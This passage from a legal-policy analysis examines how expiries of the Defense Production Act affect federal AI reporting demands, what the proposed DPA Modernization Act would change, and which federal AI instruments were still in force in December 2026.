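The next extension was even shorter. Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding bill that began as an extension of trade preferences for African countries, moved the DPA's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 1 September 2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), so this time there was no gap.

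As of early December 2026, Congress had apparently not renewed the DPA again. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on 3 December that the stopgap law was still due to expire on 11 December and that the White House budget office was preparing for another that would last until 31 March 2027. A new funding law would not by itself renew the DPA. Congress changed the act's expiry date in a separate clause in September and would have to do so again.

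Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act (DPA), for reasons unrelated to AI. The administration depends on the act for its industrial policy. In October, Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that Trump had invoked it to support oil production and refining, and the Defense Department has asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027. Congress has also renewed parts of the act about every seventeen months on average since 1950. But the act can lapse even when the government relies on it. An earlier gap, from October 1990 to August 1991, included all of the fighting in the Gulf War.

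### What a lapse does to a duty to report

If BIS had finalized its proposal and Trump had left it in place, a quarterly notice would have been due on 15 October 2025, in the middle of the six-week lapse.

The regulation would still have existed that day, but the statute that gave it force had lapsed. BIS could not have subpoenaed a company that sent nothing. The government could not have asked a court for an injunction under section 706, which had also lapsed, or prosecuted the company for refusing to file while no law required it to. A company could have treated the notice as voluntary until 12 November.

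The government can still punish violations committed before the lapse, because under a general federal statute the expiry of a temporary law does not cancel a penalty or liability already incurred, unless the temporary law expressly says so. If a company had willfully ignored a notice due in July 2025, the government could still have prosecuted it during the lapse.

The hardest case is a demand sent before section 705 expires but due afterwards. Suppose BIS writes to the developer of the pathogen model on 1 December 2026 and gives it 30 days to send its biological test results. The results are due on 31 December, but section 705 is set to expire on 11 December. If Congress does not renew the act in time, the developer can argue that it had broken no law by 11 December and had no duty after that. BIS would reply that the duty arose when the company received a lawful demand. The developer has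 the better argument, because it could not have incurred a penalty before its deadline passed. An official could avoid the dispute by setting the deadline for 10 December.

Once Congress renews the act, BIS can require notices again. Whether a company must then file the notice it skipped depends on the wording of the renewal and of BIS's rule. BIS could prevent most of the loss of information by requiring each notice to cover everything since the company's last one. The January notice would then include any training run that started during the gap. The government would still get the information late, which matters little if the company was planning to buy chips but a great deal if it released a dangerous model in November.

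A lapse could also affect confidentiality, because section 705 contains both the promise to keep answers secret and the criminal penalty for leaking them. On a literal reading, both expire along with the government's power to ask, so a developer might worry about the results it filed the year before. Other laws cover most of the risk. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without authorization, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts such information from public requests. Section 707 might also help a developer that kept reporting during a lapse and revealed methods it had promised an outside testing firm to keep secret, since the developer could argue that it was obeying a rule BIS had issued under the act.

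The 2025 lapse did not affect AI reporting, because no reporting duty was in force by then. But it shows that a permanent reporting system built on section 705 is likely to have gaps. Four expiry dates in fifteen months also give a reluctant company repeated chances to delay and see whether the authority lapses.

### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

H.R. 7688, the bill that would restrict the president's use of Title I, would also move the expiry date to 30 September 2031. That would keep a reporting rule in force through the next presidential election without a series of stopgap extensions. The Congressional Research Service describes several other changes that relate to information demands or AI.

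The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing a demand for information from $10,000 to $100,000. This could matter to a small supplier, but a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $100,000 in less than three minutes. The maximum fine for an official who leaks confidential answers would rise by the same amount, which is a large sum for an individual. The change therefore does more to reassure companies that their answers will stay confidential than to deter them from refusing.

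The president could not use the information he collects to obtain sensitive personal information, which the bill defines broadly enough to include anything whose loss could cause a person substantial embarrassment or inconvenience. Test scores and security plans would rarely raise this problem, but reports about a model's users could. If a developer reported that a customer had spent weeks asking its model about growing a virus, BIS could read the report but might not be able to use it to identify the customer. Investigators would then have to use other means, such as a warrant.

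H.R. 7688 would make questions about AI easier to defend in court by connecting them more closely to the administration of the DPA. It would expand the definition of national defense to include "public health emergency preparedness and response activities". An official could then argue that the government, in preparing for an engineered epidemic, needs to know whether a model makes one more likely. This argument is more direct than the one based on homeland security.

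The bill would also create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the Defense Production Act Committee, an interagency body that reports on the use of the act. The subcommittee would decide which technologies to cover after considering six fields, including AI and biotechnology, and would analyze their effects on activities essential to national defense. Studying AI would then be part of administering the act, and section 705 lets the president demand information for that purpose. The bill's drafters seem more interested in AI as a tool, since the subcommittee would also study how agencies and industry can use these technologies to improve efficiency and fill gaps in supply. A developer could argue that a question about terrorism falls outside the subcommittee's work. But "effects" is a broad word, and a model that helps amateurs make weapons would certainly affect activities essential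 to national defense.

The bill might also ease the government's shortage of experts. It would revise the National Defense Executive Reserve, a pool of volunteers from private life, so that people with unique expertise could train with the government and work for it temporarily in a national defense emergency. Their tasks could include reporting to the new subcommittee on uses of emerging technology. Virologists and machine-learning researchers could be very useful, although BIS would have to prevent a volunteer from one AI developer from seeing another's test results.

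The changes in the overview would strengthen a power that a president could still choose not to use. None of them would require a developer to test its model or file regular reports.

The bill's prospects were uncertain in late 2026. In August, four months after the House committee approved it, the Senate still had no matching bill. The House bill's sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio, tried to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill through his *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026). Congress had not finished the defense bill by 3 December.

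### Why the NIST framework outlived the order

NIST published the AI RMF nine months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so revoking the order did not affect it. Trump also cannot use an executive order to cancel Congress's 2020 instruction to NIST, so NIST has to maintain a framework until Congress changes the law. He can have NIST change the text, though, and the statute would probably allow a much shorter framework than the present one.

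The framework also had few opponents, since a company that disliked it could ignore it and nobody had a reason to spend money or political effort on abolishing it. The reporting duty, by contrast, bound some of the largest companies in the country, and Trump had campaigned on repealing the order that contained it. The generative AI profile survived even though Congress had not separately required it, which supports this explanation.

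In late 2026, officials could therefore still cite a detailed federal description of good testing, but no federal rule required developers to submit their results.

| Instrument | Legal basis | How it can end | Did it still stand in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | The 2020 AI act's instruction to NIST | NIST can rewrite it; only Congress can end NIST's duty to maintain one | Yes, with a revision in progress |
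| White House commitments, 2023 | The companies' own promises | A company can abandon them; by their terms they last until similar regulations take effect | Yes, without a legal penalty for breach |
| NIST testing agreements | Consent of NIST and each developer | The parties can end or renegotiate them | Yes, with five companies |
| Executive Order 14110 | The president's authority over agencies, and the DPA | A later president can revoke it in a day | No; Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
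| BIS survey, January 2024 | DPA section 705 | It ends once companies have answered | No; it was complete, and the answers remained confidential |
| BIS rule on quarterly reports | DPA section 705 | BIS can abandon a proposal; repealing a final rule takes a new rule or an act of Congress | No; it never became final |
| BIS rule on foreign cloud customers | IEEPA and Trump's January 2021 order | BIS can withdraw the draft; the emergency ends unless the president renews it each year | Apparently still a draft |
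| DPA section 705 | Statute with an expiry date | It lapses unless Congress renews it | Yes, but due to expire on 11 December |
| DPA section 708 | Statute without an expiry date | Congress can repeal it | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | The president's authority over agencies | A later president can revoke it in a day | Yes, as a voluntary process |
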